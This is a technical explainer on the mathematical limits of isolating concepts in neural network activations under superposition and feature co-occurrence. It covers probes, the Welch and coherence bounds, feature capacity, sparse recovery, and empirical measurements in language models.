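# Mathematical limits on isolating a concept in a neural network when features co-occur

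## What does it mean to isolate a concept in a network?

Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers called an activation vector, which has several thousand entries in a large language model. The vector encodes properties of the input that later layers use, such as whether the text is in French, mentions Paris or has an angry tone. Interpretability researchers call such a property a concept, or a feature. Isolating a concept means detecting, removing or strengthening it without affecting anything else.

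Isolating a concept is hard for two reasons. Language has far more concepts than a layer has numbers, so concepts have to share those numbers. Concepts also co-occur, as when texts that mention Paris tend to mention France.

### The linear model

Most of the mathematics starts from a picture that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, brought into wide use. Each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of whatever concepts the input contains, each scaled by its strength:

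x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_N a_N + noise = Az + noise

The activation vector x has n entries. The number zᵢ is the strength of concept i on this input, and the vector aᵢ is its representation direction. The N directions are the columns of the matrix A, called the dictionary, and the noise term covers whatever the N concepts leave out. Only the step from the concept strengths to x has to be linear. Whether a text is sarcastic may be a very complicated function of its words, but sarcasm contributes to x by adding its direction multiplied by its strength.

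When N is greater than n, the network stores its concepts in superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the N concept directions must overlap, and there is a mathematical lower bound on how much. Sparsity makes this overlap tolerable. It means that at most k concepts are active (have nonzero strength) on any one input, with k far below N. An inactive concept adds nothing to x, so it doesn't interfere with the others. Elhage and colleagues showed this effect by training small networks to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it represented more than two, in overlapping directions.

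Superposition is distinct from single neurons responding to several unrelated things, though the two are easy to confuse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates them with a small example in which two concepts are stored along perpendicular axes, one per neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts, but the directions are still perpendicular and rotating them back completely undoes the mixing. Isolating a concept therefore depends on the angle between directions, not on which neurons they involve.

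The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every concept is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has been refuted by counterexamples, such as the circle in which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week. The weak form is hard to refute because a concept that is not a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, layer, concept and data. The choice of concept can matter a lot. In a network trained on records of Othello games, linear probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors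 in Language Models* (2025), provides indirect evidence from interventions. Adding a fixed vector to the activations changes some behaviours reliably and others hardly at all, and Braun suspects that a single direction approximates the second kind badly. A limit derived from x = Az applies to the layers and concepts that the equation describes fairly well.

### Directions and probes

In a simple example, two concepts are each active on half of all inputs at strength 1, and they agree (both on or both off) on 90% of inputs. They are therefore on together for 45% of inputs, compared with 25% if they were independent, and their correlation is 0.8. The layer has two dimensions, and the concepts' directions are a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The inner product of these directions, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, is 0.6. Because both vectors have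 length 1, this is also the cosine of the angle between them.

The simplest way to read concept 1 is to take the inner product of x with a₁, which gives z₁ + 0.6z₂. The second term is interference, the part of a concept's reading that comes from other concepts. Any vector b₁ can serve as the probe instead of a₁, and it reads z₁ without interference if its inner product is 1 with a₁ and 0 with a₂. The first condition fixes the first entry of b₁ at 1. If q is the second entry, the second condition is then 0.6 + 0.8q = 0, so q = −0.75. The same steps for concept 2 give b₂ = (0, 1.25).

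| Active concepts | Share of inputs | x | Reading with a₁ | Reading with b₁ | Reading with b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 45% | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only | 5% | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 only | 5% | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 45% | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.8 on the a₁ reading still sorts all four cases correctly, but a little noise would cause errors. So would concept 2 appearing at strength 2, which raises the reading to 1.2. The probe b₁ avoids both problems, but it has length 1.25, compared with 1 for a₁, so it magnifies noise by a factor of 1.25. For two unit directions with cosine c, this factor is 1/√(1 − c²), or about 7 when c is 0.99, so a probe that separates the concepts exactly can still be too noisy to use.

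The distinction between directions and probes is older than the study of language models. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) makes it for brain recordings, where directions are called patterns and probes are called filters. In the paper's simplest case, one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second reading from the first, so it gives the two sensors weights of equal size even though the second picks up no brain signal. A filter's weights therefore don't reliably show where the signal is. When there are as many signals as sensors, the filters are the columns of the inverse transpose of the pattern matrix, which is how b₁ and b₂ follow from a₁ and a₂.

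Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, state the distinction as two claims about a network. Linear representation means that x = Az. Linear accessibility means that for each concept some probe bᵢ recovers zᵢ to within a set error. The interference of concept j with concept i is the inner product of bᵢ with aⱼ, so each probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' directions, but the directions themselves may lie close together. As an extreme case, they construct dictionaries in which all the directions point almost the same way and each probe is almost perpendicular to its own concept's direction, yet every reading is accurate. This construction requires long vectors. If all directions and probes have length close to 1 and the readings are accurate, each probe must line up with its concept's direction, and the directions of different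 concepts must be nearly perpendicular.

In trained language models, a probe and the pattern computed from it by Haufe's method point in different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two for 150 probes in two models and reports a median cosine of 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The pattern had almost the same direction (cosine 0.99) as the mean difference, which is the average activation with the property minus the average without it.

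### Why two concepts separate and N do not

The calculation for the pair worked because each probe had two equations and two unknown entries. If a third concept is added to the same plane, with direction a₃ = (0, 1), an input that contains only concept 3 gives −0.75 on b₁ and 1.25 on b₂, which is higher than the reading concept 2 itself produces on b₂. No probe can isolate concept 1 from the other two, because it would have to be perpendicular to both a₂ and a₃, and the only such vector in the plane is the zero vector.

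Let B be the matrix whose columns are the N probes. If the probes separate every concept exactly, BᵀA is the N × N identity matrix, whose rank (the number of independent columns) is N. But A has only n rows, so the rank of BᵀA is at most n. Exact separation is therefore impossible whenever N exceeds n.

This argument rules out exact linear separation of all the concepts together. A single concept can still be separated exactly if its direction is not in the span of all the others, and a network could in principle reserve a dimension for one important concept. When N > n, at most n − 1 concepts can be separated this way. The argument also assumes that the concepts' strengths can vary freely, that the error must be zero, and that the reading is linear. Relaxing any of these assumptions makes more separation possible.

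### Overlap and co-occurrence

The pair is entangled twice over, once because its directions overlap and once because its concepts appear together. Either can happen without the other.

Suppose first that the directions stay the same but two independent coin flips decide which concepts are on. Knowing whether one concept is on then doesn't help predict the other, but reading with a₁ still gives z₁ + 0.6z₂, so the interference remains. The probes b₁ and b₂ work as before, because the equations used to derive them don't include the concepts' frequencies.

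If the directions are instead perpendicular, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the concepts again agree on 90% of inputs, they do not interfere, because each coordinate represents one concept. But someone who sees only the first coordinate can still guess concept 2 correctly 90% of the time. A researcher who estimates the direction of concept 1 by the mean difference will get (1, 0.8) instead of (1, 0), because concept 2 is on in 90% of the inputs that have concept 1 and in 10% of those that lack it. That estimate is close to an equal mix of the two directions. Rearranging the directions would not help, because they are already perpendicular.

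In trained networks, concepts that occur together also tend to have overlapping directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, between concepts that share dimensions because they rarely or never occur together, from structural interference, where the sharing follows real structure in the data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, observed structural interference forming in small networks trained to compress and reconstruct a record of which of 10,000 common words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Words that appear together ended up with overlapping directions, so "December" adds to the reading of "Christmas" when both are present. For 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better with its usual neighbours present than from the word alone. This overlap helps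 the network be accurate on typical text but makes it harder to tell whether "Christmas" in particular is present, because part of its reading comes from "December".

Experiments on large models often cannot determine why changing one concept also changes another. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering models along one of two axes of cultural values also moved them along the other. On legal scenarios, the unintended movement was between 0.52 and 0.77 of the intended movement, depending on the model. But the same two axes correlate at 0.474 across countries in survey data. The models may store the axes along overlapping directions, or they may have correctly learned that the values go together. The ratio alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

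### Four tasks

Isolation covers several different jobs, with different limits.

Recovery means working out from x which concepts are active and how strongly, given the dictionary A. Garg and colleagues require every strength to be estimated within a fixed error on every input with at most k active concepts. Prieto and colleagues average the error over the data, which is more lenient because a rare failure adds little to the average. Collateral interference is the error in one concept's estimate caused by the other concepts, and it depends on the decoder as well as on A. Shi and colleagues give the smallest example, two concepts in a single dimension with directions +1 and −1, so that x = z₁ − z₂. If the concepts are independent and equally frequent, no linear probe explains more than half of either one's variance, however rare they are. A decoder that assigns positive values of x to concept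 1 and negative values to concept 2 is exact unless both are on, when they cancel and x is 0. This exception hardly matters when the concepts are rare and independent. But if they agree on 90% of inputs, as in the running pair, x is 0 on nine inputs in ten, half with both concepts on and half with neither, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

Identification is harder because the directions are unknown and only a collection of activations is available. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few active units. The method succeeds if it finds every aᵢ, though their order, signs and lengths may differ. Interference here appears as a blended direction, such as the (1, 0.8) above. Shi and colleagues point out that a method can read strengths accurately without finding the directions that generated the data.

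Steering means adding a vector to x to raise or lower one concept. It succeeds if the network's behaviour changes as intended, and any other change is collateral. Adding a₁ in the running pair raises the reading of b₁ by 1 and leaves b₂ at 0. But if the later layers read concept 2 along a₂, the same addition raises the reading of concept 2 by 0.6. The statement in *Spectral Superposition* that changing one feature inevitably perturbs others is therefore too strong for two concepts in two dimensions, where the effect on the other concept depends on how the rest of the network reads it.

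The best vector for steering need not be the best one for reading. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between a noise-adjusted probe and the mean difference, for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing. They held the side effect of steering constant, measuring it as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures side effects in much the same way, using 50 unrelated prompts. When concepts co-occur, the most likely side effect is a shift in a closely related concept. These measures catch general damage but can easily miss such a shift, because neutral text may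 hardly involve the related concept.

Erasure changes the activations so that a concept can no longer be read from them. It may count as successful when no linear probe predicts the concept better than a guess made without looking at x or, under a stricter standard, when no decoder of any kind does. Erasure can also remove information about other concepts. In the example of the perpendicular pair, setting the first coordinate to zero empties concept 1's own direction and leaves concept 2 intact, but a probe on the second coordinate still guesses concept 1 correctly on 90% of inputs. Any erasure method that keeps concept 2 perfectly readable leaves that guess available.

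## How much must concept directions overlap, and how much do they?

Frame theory, the study of sets of vectors that outnumber their dimensions, gives a small lower limit on how much concept directions must overlap. With 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine between any two must be at least about 0.015. Trained networks come fairly close to the limit on average, but the directions of concepts that occur together can overlap far more than the limit requires.

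### The smallest possible total

Let all N directions have length 1. Their inner products form the N × N matrix G = AᵀA, with aᵢ·aⱼ in row i and column j. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they sum to N. That sum also equals the sum of G's eigenvalues, the factors by which G stretches vectors along its principal axes. Because A has only n rows, at most n eigenvalues are nonzero. If n numbers sum to N, their squares sum to at least N²/n, with equality when every number is N/n. The squared entries of G have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal gives

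sum of (aᵢ·aⱼ)² over all i ≠ j ≥ N²/n − N = N(N − n)/n

The sum counts each pair of directions twice, once for each direction, so dividing it by N shows that a direction's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least N/n − 1 on average.

The total reaches this minimum exactly when all n eigenvalues equal N/n. Mathematicians call such a set of directions a tight frame. It covers the space evenly, in the sense that for any vector of length 1, the squared inner products with the N directions add up to N/n. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, form a tight frame. Each pair has cosine −1/2, so the six squared overlaps (two for each pair) sum to 1.5, which equals the minimum, 3 × (3 − 2)/2.

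The sum has N(N − 1) terms, and the largest term is at least as big as the average. This gives a lower bound on the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different directions:

μ ≥ √((N − n) / (n(N − 1)))

Lloyd Welch published this bound in 1974. Directions that meet it form an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair has the same absolute cosine. The three directions at 120 degrees form one. Elhage and colleagues also found five evenly spaced directions in a plane in their small networks. These form a tight frame but not an equiangular one, because their cosines are 0.31 and −0.81. The larger absolute cosine, 0.81, exceeds the Welch bound of 0.61. Equiangular tight frames exist only for certain combinations of n and N, and never for real vectors when N exceeds n(n + 1)/2.

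### Better probes do not lower the total

A probe bᵢ that differs from aᵢ can remove all interference between two concepts, as the earlier two-dimensional example showed, but such probes cannot reduce the total interference across all N concepts. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves this for the matrix M = BᵀA, whose entry in row i and column j is the reading of probe i when concept j alone is active at strength 1.

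If every probe reads its own concept as 1, the diagonal of M again sums to N. M need not be symmetric, so the proof replaces eigenvalues with singular values, which also measure how much a matrix stretches vectors but are never negative. At most n of them are nonzero, because M has rank at most n, and their sum is at least the sum of the diagonal. Their squares therefore sum to at least N²/n, and so do the squared entries of M. As before, the squared interference terms sum to at least N(N − n)/n, and the largest interference is at least the Welch bound. The lengths of the directions don't matter here, so the result also covers dictionaries whose directions are nearly parallel.

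The Welch bound depends on the assumption about the diagonal because it limits interference relative to signal. Borobia and colleagues use the three directions at 120 degrees as probes and multiply them by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20. The largest interference falls to 1/20, ten times below the bound of 1/2. But the probes' readings of their own concepts also fall to 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20, and rescaling those readings to 1 brings the largest interference back to 1/2.

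This also explains why a result from Shi and colleagues is consistent with the bound. They consider N independent concepts with equal variance σ² and no noise. If each direction serves as its own probe, the squared errors of the N readings sum to at least σ²N(N − n)/n. The best linear probes can reduce the sum to σ²(N − n), which is smaller by a factor of N/n. In a tight frame, those probes are the directions multiplied by n/N. They shrink signal and interference equally, so the concepts are no easier to tell apart. The error falls because a reading closer to zero has a smaller squared error, on average, than one with the full interference.

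The same accounting works for single concepts. The feature capacity of concept i is

Cᵢ = |aᵢ|⁴ / (sum of (aᵢ·aⱼ)² over all j, including i)

For directions of length 1, a concept's capacity equals 1/(1 + the sum of its squared overlaps with all other concepts). It is 1 for a direction perpendicular to all the others. The capacities of all N concepts sum to at most n, the number of dimensions, so capacity works like a share of a dimension. Two concepts on opposite ends of one axis have a capacity of 1/2 each, three in a triangle have 2/3 each, and five in a pentagon have 2/5 each.

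If the probe can be any vector, the corresponding quantity is the leverage, hᵢ = aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ. Borobia and colleagues show that the smallest possible sum of squared interference for concept i is 1/hᵢ − 1, so a leverage of 1 means some probe separates the concept with no interference. The leverages sum to n when the directions span the space, so if one concept has a dimension of its own, the leverages of the others sum to only n − 1. The total interference under the best probes reaches its lower limit only if every concept has the same leverage, n/N.

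### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

The Welch bound stays below 1/√n however large N becomes, so it limits the number of directions only when the maximum allowed overlap is below 1/√n. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) states that if no two directions overlap by more than ε, and ε is below 1/√n, then N is at most n(1 − ε²)/(1 − nε²). With n = 4,096, 1/√n is 1/64, or 0.0156. A maximum overlap of 0.01 then allows at most about 6,900 directions, and a maximum of 0.015 allows at most about 52,000.

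When the allowed overlap ε is above 1/√n, the number of directions that fit can grow exponentially with n. If N directions are chosen at random, the probability that any given pair has an absolute cosine above ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so when N is at most e^(nε²/4), the expected number of pairs above the limit is less than one, and some choice of directions has none. For n = 4,096, this guarantees about 28,000 directions with overlaps up to 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with overlaps up to 0.2. Constructions based on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about preserving distances when data are compressed into fewer dimensions, give the same kind of growth.

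A theorem by Noga Alon shows that no cleverer arrangement can do much better. It concerns symmetric matrices with ones on the diagonal and entries of at most ε elsewhere, which is what G looks like when all directions are nearly perpendicular. As *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* states it, the rank of such an N × N matrix is at least

c · log N / (ε² · log(1/ε))

for some constant c, when ε lies between 1/√n and 1/2. Random directions need a number of dimensions proportional to log N/ε², so the two results differ only by the factor log(1/ε) and a constant. The theorem also applies to separate probes. Averaging the matrix of readings M with its transpose gives a symmetric matrix with ones on the diagonal, no larger errors and a rank of at most 2n. *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix* (2024) uses the simplest consequence: even with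 a fixed error, the number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to log N.

These counts concern pairs of directions. How many concepts can be active on the same input is a separate and much tighter limit.

### A layer with 4,096 dimensions

Suppose that a layer has n = 4,096 dimensions and stores N = 65,536 concepts, or 16 per dimension. Language models operate at this scale. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that the last step of Llama 3 8B computes a score for each of more than 128,000 possible next tokens from an activation vector of 4,096 numbers.

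With 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the squared overlaps of one direction with all the others must sum to at least 65,536/4,096 − 1 = 15 on average. The Welch bound, the lowest possible value for the largest overlap, is √(15/65,535), or about 0.0151. Three arrangements distribute the same total in very different ways.

| Arrangement | Squared overlaps of one direction, summed | Largest overlap |
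|---|---|---|
| One perpendicular basis, repeated 16 times | 15 | 1 |
| 16 mutually unbiased bases | 15 | 0.0156 |
| Random directions | about 16 | about 0.10 |
| *Lower bound* | *15 on average* | *0.0151* |

The first arrangement uses 4,096 different directions, each shared by 16 concepts. Borobia and colleagues use repeated bases like this to show that a dictionary can have the smallest possible total overlap while some of its concepts are indistinguishable. The second arrangement consists of 16 different bases of 4,096 perpendicular directions, rotated so that any two directions from different bases have an absolute cosine of 1/64. Mathematicians construct such bases from Kerdock codes, a family of error-correcting codes. The largest overlap in this arrangement is within 4% of the Welch bound. No arrangement of this size meets the bound exactly, because it would have to be a real equiangular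 tight frame. When N ≠ 2n, such a frame requires 1/μ to be an odd integer, and at the bound 1/μ is 66.1.

Random directions come close to the minimum total, but their largest overlap is more than six times the Welch bound. A typical pair overlaps by around 1/64. With more than two billion pairs, however, a few will lie about six standard deviations out, which is why the largest overlap reaches 0.10.

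The Welch bound hardly rises if N grows further, but related bounds can exceed it. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) gives versions based on higher powers of the overlaps. The version with fourth powers becomes useful once N exceeds n(n + 1)/2, which is about 8.4 million here. For 100 million directions, it raises the lower limit on the largest overlap from 0.0156 to 0.018, which is still too low to force any two concepts to be close.

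### How training arranges the directions

When concepts are independent and equally important, small networks use nearly all of their capacity. *Spectral Superposition* reports 3,200 training runs with 1,024 concepts in 16 to 512 dimensions, in which the feature capacities summed to about n, the number of dimensions. The paper also proves that if the sum is exactly n, the concepts split into groups that occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces, and the directions in each group form a tight frame.

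Even when the total is full, it can be shared very unevenly among concepts. In a separate set of 400 small networks, Borobia and colleagues compared two training losses. Networks trained with a loss based on the fourth power of the errors had a total interference within 0.1% of the lower limit under the best linear probes. Networks trained with squared errors had 19 to 32 times the limit. Some concepts in the squared-error networks had much shorter directions than others, so their signal was weak compared with the interference.

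Elhage and colleagues first examined correlated concepts in 2022, using sets of artificial concepts that were always active together and sets in which only one could be active at a time. When the networks had enough room, they stored concepts that occurred together in perpendicular directions. Overlap between these concepts would have caused interference on every input that contained them. With less room, the networks placed them side by side, so that each raised the reading of the other. With still less, they stored only the sum of the two and lost the difference. Concepts that never occurred together often received opposite directions, where the interference is negative and easy to filter out.

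In a larger network with two sets of correlated concepts, the directions within each set were almost perpendicular, although directions from different sets overlapped. If large language models had the same structure, co-occurring concepts would be the easiest to separate. But the correlations in those experiments were simple. The concepts in each set switched on and off together, while their strengths varied independently.

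Prieto and colleagues instead used correlations from real text. They trained networks to reconstruct which of 10,000 words appear in a Wikipedia passage from the WikiText-103 dataset. Each of the roughly 1.6 million training examples covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and leaves out common function words. The network adds up the directions of the words that are present to get x. For each word, it then takes the inner product of x with that word's direction, adds a learned offset and replaces a negative result with zero (a ReLU). Because the words themselves are the concepts, the experimenters know every concept's strength and direction.

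Before the offset, the reading of word i is

|aᵢ|²zᵢ + sum of (aᵢ·aⱼ)zⱼ over all j ≠ i

If |aᵢ| is less than 1, the first term is too small, and interference can make up the difference. Prieto and colleagues show that, in a network without the ReLU, it can do so fully if the covariance matrix of the concept strengths has a rank of at most n, meaning that the N strengths vary in no more than n independent ways. The best such network then reconstructs every example exactly, and the interference on word i equals the missing part, (1 − |aᵢ|²)zᵢ.

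The simplest case is two words that always occur together, stored in one dimension. Both have the direction 1/√2, so each squared length is 1/2 and the inner product is also 1/2. When both words are present, each reading is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which is correct. If only one word appears, both readings are 1/2, and x is the same whichever word it was. Reconstruction is therefore perfect on the training data, but the two concepts cannot be isolated.

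Real text meets the condition only approximately. A limited number of patterns explains much of the variation in which words appear, and the remaining variation causes errors. The offset and the ReLU remove some of these errors, especially false readings of absent words.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, pushes networks towards this solution. A network that reads each word separately needs every direction to have a length close to 1, so the squared lengths sum to about N. One that relies on shared patterns needs a sum of only n. With N = 10,000 words and n = 200 dimensions, the first sum is about fifty times the second.

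The resulting directions followed the meaning of the words, forming clusters such as sports, verbs and proper names at n = 200. The clusters weakened at n = 800 but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The months formed a circle in calendar order, because January appears more often near December and February than near August. No two months had perpendicular directions, yet a linear decoder trained on the activations recovered the months with 98% of their variance explained. The decoder was accurate despite the overlap because the correlations in the test data matched those in the training data.

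The network reconstructed words much less well when they appeared alone. When "Christmas" was the only word present, its reading was only 0.2 instead of 1. When all twelve months were present, their contributions almost cancelled out, which prevented a false reading of "Christmas". The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" alone, but it explained more than half of the word's variance in normal text. Even poorly reconstructed words had directions in the right cluster, so a direction's sensible position is weak evidence that the concept can be read individually.

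The number of dimensions a network has affects which concepts overlap. In an artificial setup with 12 concepts whose correlations ran in a cycle, the network arranged the concepts in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them all perpendicular. In the text experiments, the months became nearly perpendicular at a size where Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. Prieto and colleagues don't have a complete theory of when a network relies on correlations and when it filters out interference. They found similar clusters and circles in a small two-layer transformer, the type of network used for language models.

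Stevinson and colleagues provide further evidence that correlations determine the arrangement. They trained classifiers on artificial data and searched for small input changes that used interference to cause errors. As the networks' arrangements became more alike, the share of these changes that also caused errors in a second network rose from 5% to 98%.

A researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that such structure is a problem for the usual account of superposition. If directions overlapped only because the space was crowded, the cosines between them would have no particular meaning. In language models these cosines clearly do have meaning, since the weekdays form a circle in order. A circle can also form without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with each pair of numbers appearing only once, so the numbers were uncorrelated.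 The network still arranged them in a circle, because it used their sines and cosines in the calculation. To attribute an overlap to co-occurrence, one has to check how often the concepts occur together.

### Overlap in language models

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a large model, so measurements usually rely on dictionaries estimated from its activations. Borobia and colleagues examined 24 dictionaries from sparse autoencoders and 16 weight matrices from a language model, with 4.5 to 85.3 directions per dimension. For each, they divided the total squared interference under the best linear probes by the lower limit. Random directions of the same number and dimension gave ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 real matrices had more interference, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018.

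The excess seems to come from what the models have learned. Borobia and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the small model SmolLM2-135M and on a copy of it with random weights. The random copy's ratios were between 1.0038 and 1.0065, lower than the real model's in all ten layers. This is only one model, but the comparison rules out the simplest alternative, that fitting a sparse autoencoder always produces such an excess. The ratio varied widely between layers, and in Qwen3-8B it was 1.2018 at layer 17 but 1.0178 at the last layer. It barely changed with the size of the dictionary. For Pythia-160m, it was 1.067 with 5.3 directions per dimension and 1.073 with 85.3.

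Individual pairs of directions can overlap heavily even when the ratio is close to 1, because the ratio measures only how unequal the leverages are. A basis repeated 16 times, for example, has perfectly equal leverages even though every direction has 15 exact copies. *DB-KSVD* (2025), which introduces a method for learning dictionaries, reports the largest inner product of each direction with any other in dictionaries of 4,096 directions for Gemma 2 2B. A noticeable group of directions had a value close to 1, so they were almost parallel to another direction in the same dictionary. These values are far above the Welch bound, which is about 0.014 for 4,096 directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional activation space. Some of these near-copies may be one concept that the method found twice. A variant that learns a series of nested dictionaries had considerably less overlap, so part of the overlap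 comes from the choice of method.

As expected, directions overlap less on average when there are more dimensions. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of several models for two collections of captioned images. For all the autoencoder settings shown, the mean absolute inner product between different directions fell as the number of dimensions rose.

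Much of the overlap in a dictionary is also unnecessary for the model's task. Miller and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with and without a penalty on squared overlaps. They then fixed the autoencoder's directions and retrained the model around them on mathematical word problems. The total squared overlap fell steadily as they increased the penalty from zero, while accuracy stayed about the same. This shows that a model can solve these problems about as accurately with directions closer to perpendicular, but because the model adapted to the new dictionary, it doesn't show how much the original directions overlapped.

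For isolation, overlap matters most among concepts that are active together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) notes, for vision-model dictionaries, that two nearly parallel directions cause little trouble if their concepts never appear on the same input. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures overlap with the Babel function, which adds up the overlaps between one direction and a group of others instead of considering only the worst pair. It does this for whole dictionaries and for the directions active on the same input. The two results can differ considerably, so the overlap of a whole dictionary is a poor guide to actual interference.

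Averages can miss the overlap between related concepts. In the layer with 4,096 dimensions, a concept might have a cosine of 0.5 with each of ten closely related concepts, while all other directions are random. That cosine is 33 times the Welch bound, but the ten concepts add only 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 to a sum of squared overlaps that is already about 16. A dictionary's total overlap can therefore be near the minimum while its related concepts overlap tens of times more than they need to. The experiments with Wikipedia text show that co-occurrence can produce this kind of clustering, and the ordered circles and clusters in language models suggest that it happens there too. The dictionary measurements don't sort pairs by how often their concepts occur together, so how common this clustering is in large models remains uncertain.

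## How many concepts can be active at once and still be read apart?

In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 stored concepts, one fixed linear map can read every combination of about 30 active concepts if the directions are well arranged, but only about 5 if they are random. A decoder that searches for the fewest concepts that explain x can read far more. These figures assume that the dictionary A is known and that any k concepts may be active together, whether or not they tend to co-occur.

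### When x has only one explanation

Suppose two different lists of concept strengths, z and z′, each with at most k nonzero entries, produce the same x. Then A(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so some group of at most 2k directions has a weighted sum of zero with nonzero weights. The spark of A is the size of the smallest such group. If k is less than half the spark, two different lists with at most k nonzero entries cannot produce the same x. Otherwise, if strengths can be negative, splitting the smallest group into two halves gives two different lists that do.

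The three directions at 120 degrees sum to zero, so their spark is 3. If we know only one concept is active, we can therefore tell from x which one it is and how strong it is. But concepts 1 and 2 together at strength 1 give the same x as concept 3 at strength −1. Ruling out negative strengths removes this collision. However, Shi and colleagues point out that all three concepts at equal strength give x = 0, the same as an input with no active concepts.

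The spark is at most n + 1, and randomly chosen directions reach this maximum with probability 1 (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*). With 4,096 dimensions, x is then unique when up to 2,048 concepts are active.

This number has little practical value. Trying every possible set of active concepts is infeasible, because there are about 10¹²² ways to choose 33 concepts from 65,536. Uniqueness also does not protect against noise, which can make one of two nearly parallel directions look like the other. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) established that recovery is stable when few enough concepts are active and the dictionary has a favourable structure, such as low coherence.

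Computing the spark of a large dictionary is also impractical, but the coherence μ gives a lower limit on it. Take p directions of length 1 whose weighted sum is zero, and let cᵢ be the largest weight in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with aᵢ gives

cᵢ = −(sum of cⱼ(aⱼ·aᵢ) over all j ≠ i)

The right side has p − 1 terms, none larger than μ|cᵢ| in absolute value. So (p − 1)μ must be at least 1, and the spark is at least 1 + 1/μ. It follows that k active concepts have a unique x whenever

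k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Donoho and Elad introduced this condition, which also guarantees that a simple greedy method, orthogonal matching pursuit, finds the active concepts. The method picks the direction with the largest absolute inner product with x, fits the strengths of all directions picked so far, subtracts their contribution from x and repeats on the remainder. If the strongest active concept has strength 1, its reading is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ, while the reading of an inactive concept is at most kμ. The first bound exceeds the second exactly when the condition holds, so the condition ensures that the first pick is correct. Bruckstein and colleagues show that the same argument works for every later pick.

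For the layer with 4,096 dimensions, a coherence equal to the Welch bound would guarantee recovery of 33 active concepts. The 16 mutually unbiased bases guarantee 32. Random directions, with a largest overlap of about 0.10, guarantee only 5.

### Why the coherence condition stops near √n

When N is much larger than n, the Welch bound keeps μ at about 1/√n or more, so the condition never guarantees that many more than √n/2 active concepts can be read apart. Specialists call this the square-root bottleneck. It comes from the proof's worst-case assumptions that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that all the interference adds up.

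A less conservative version adds up a direction's 2k − 1 largest overlaps instead of multiplying the single largest overlap by 2k − 1. *On the Sparsity Bound for the Existence of a Unique Solution* (2021) derives a condition of this kind. Tropp had earlier introduced a similar sum, called cumulative coherence, in *Greed is Good*. For the random directions in the example, this version raises the guarantee from 5 concepts to about 7.

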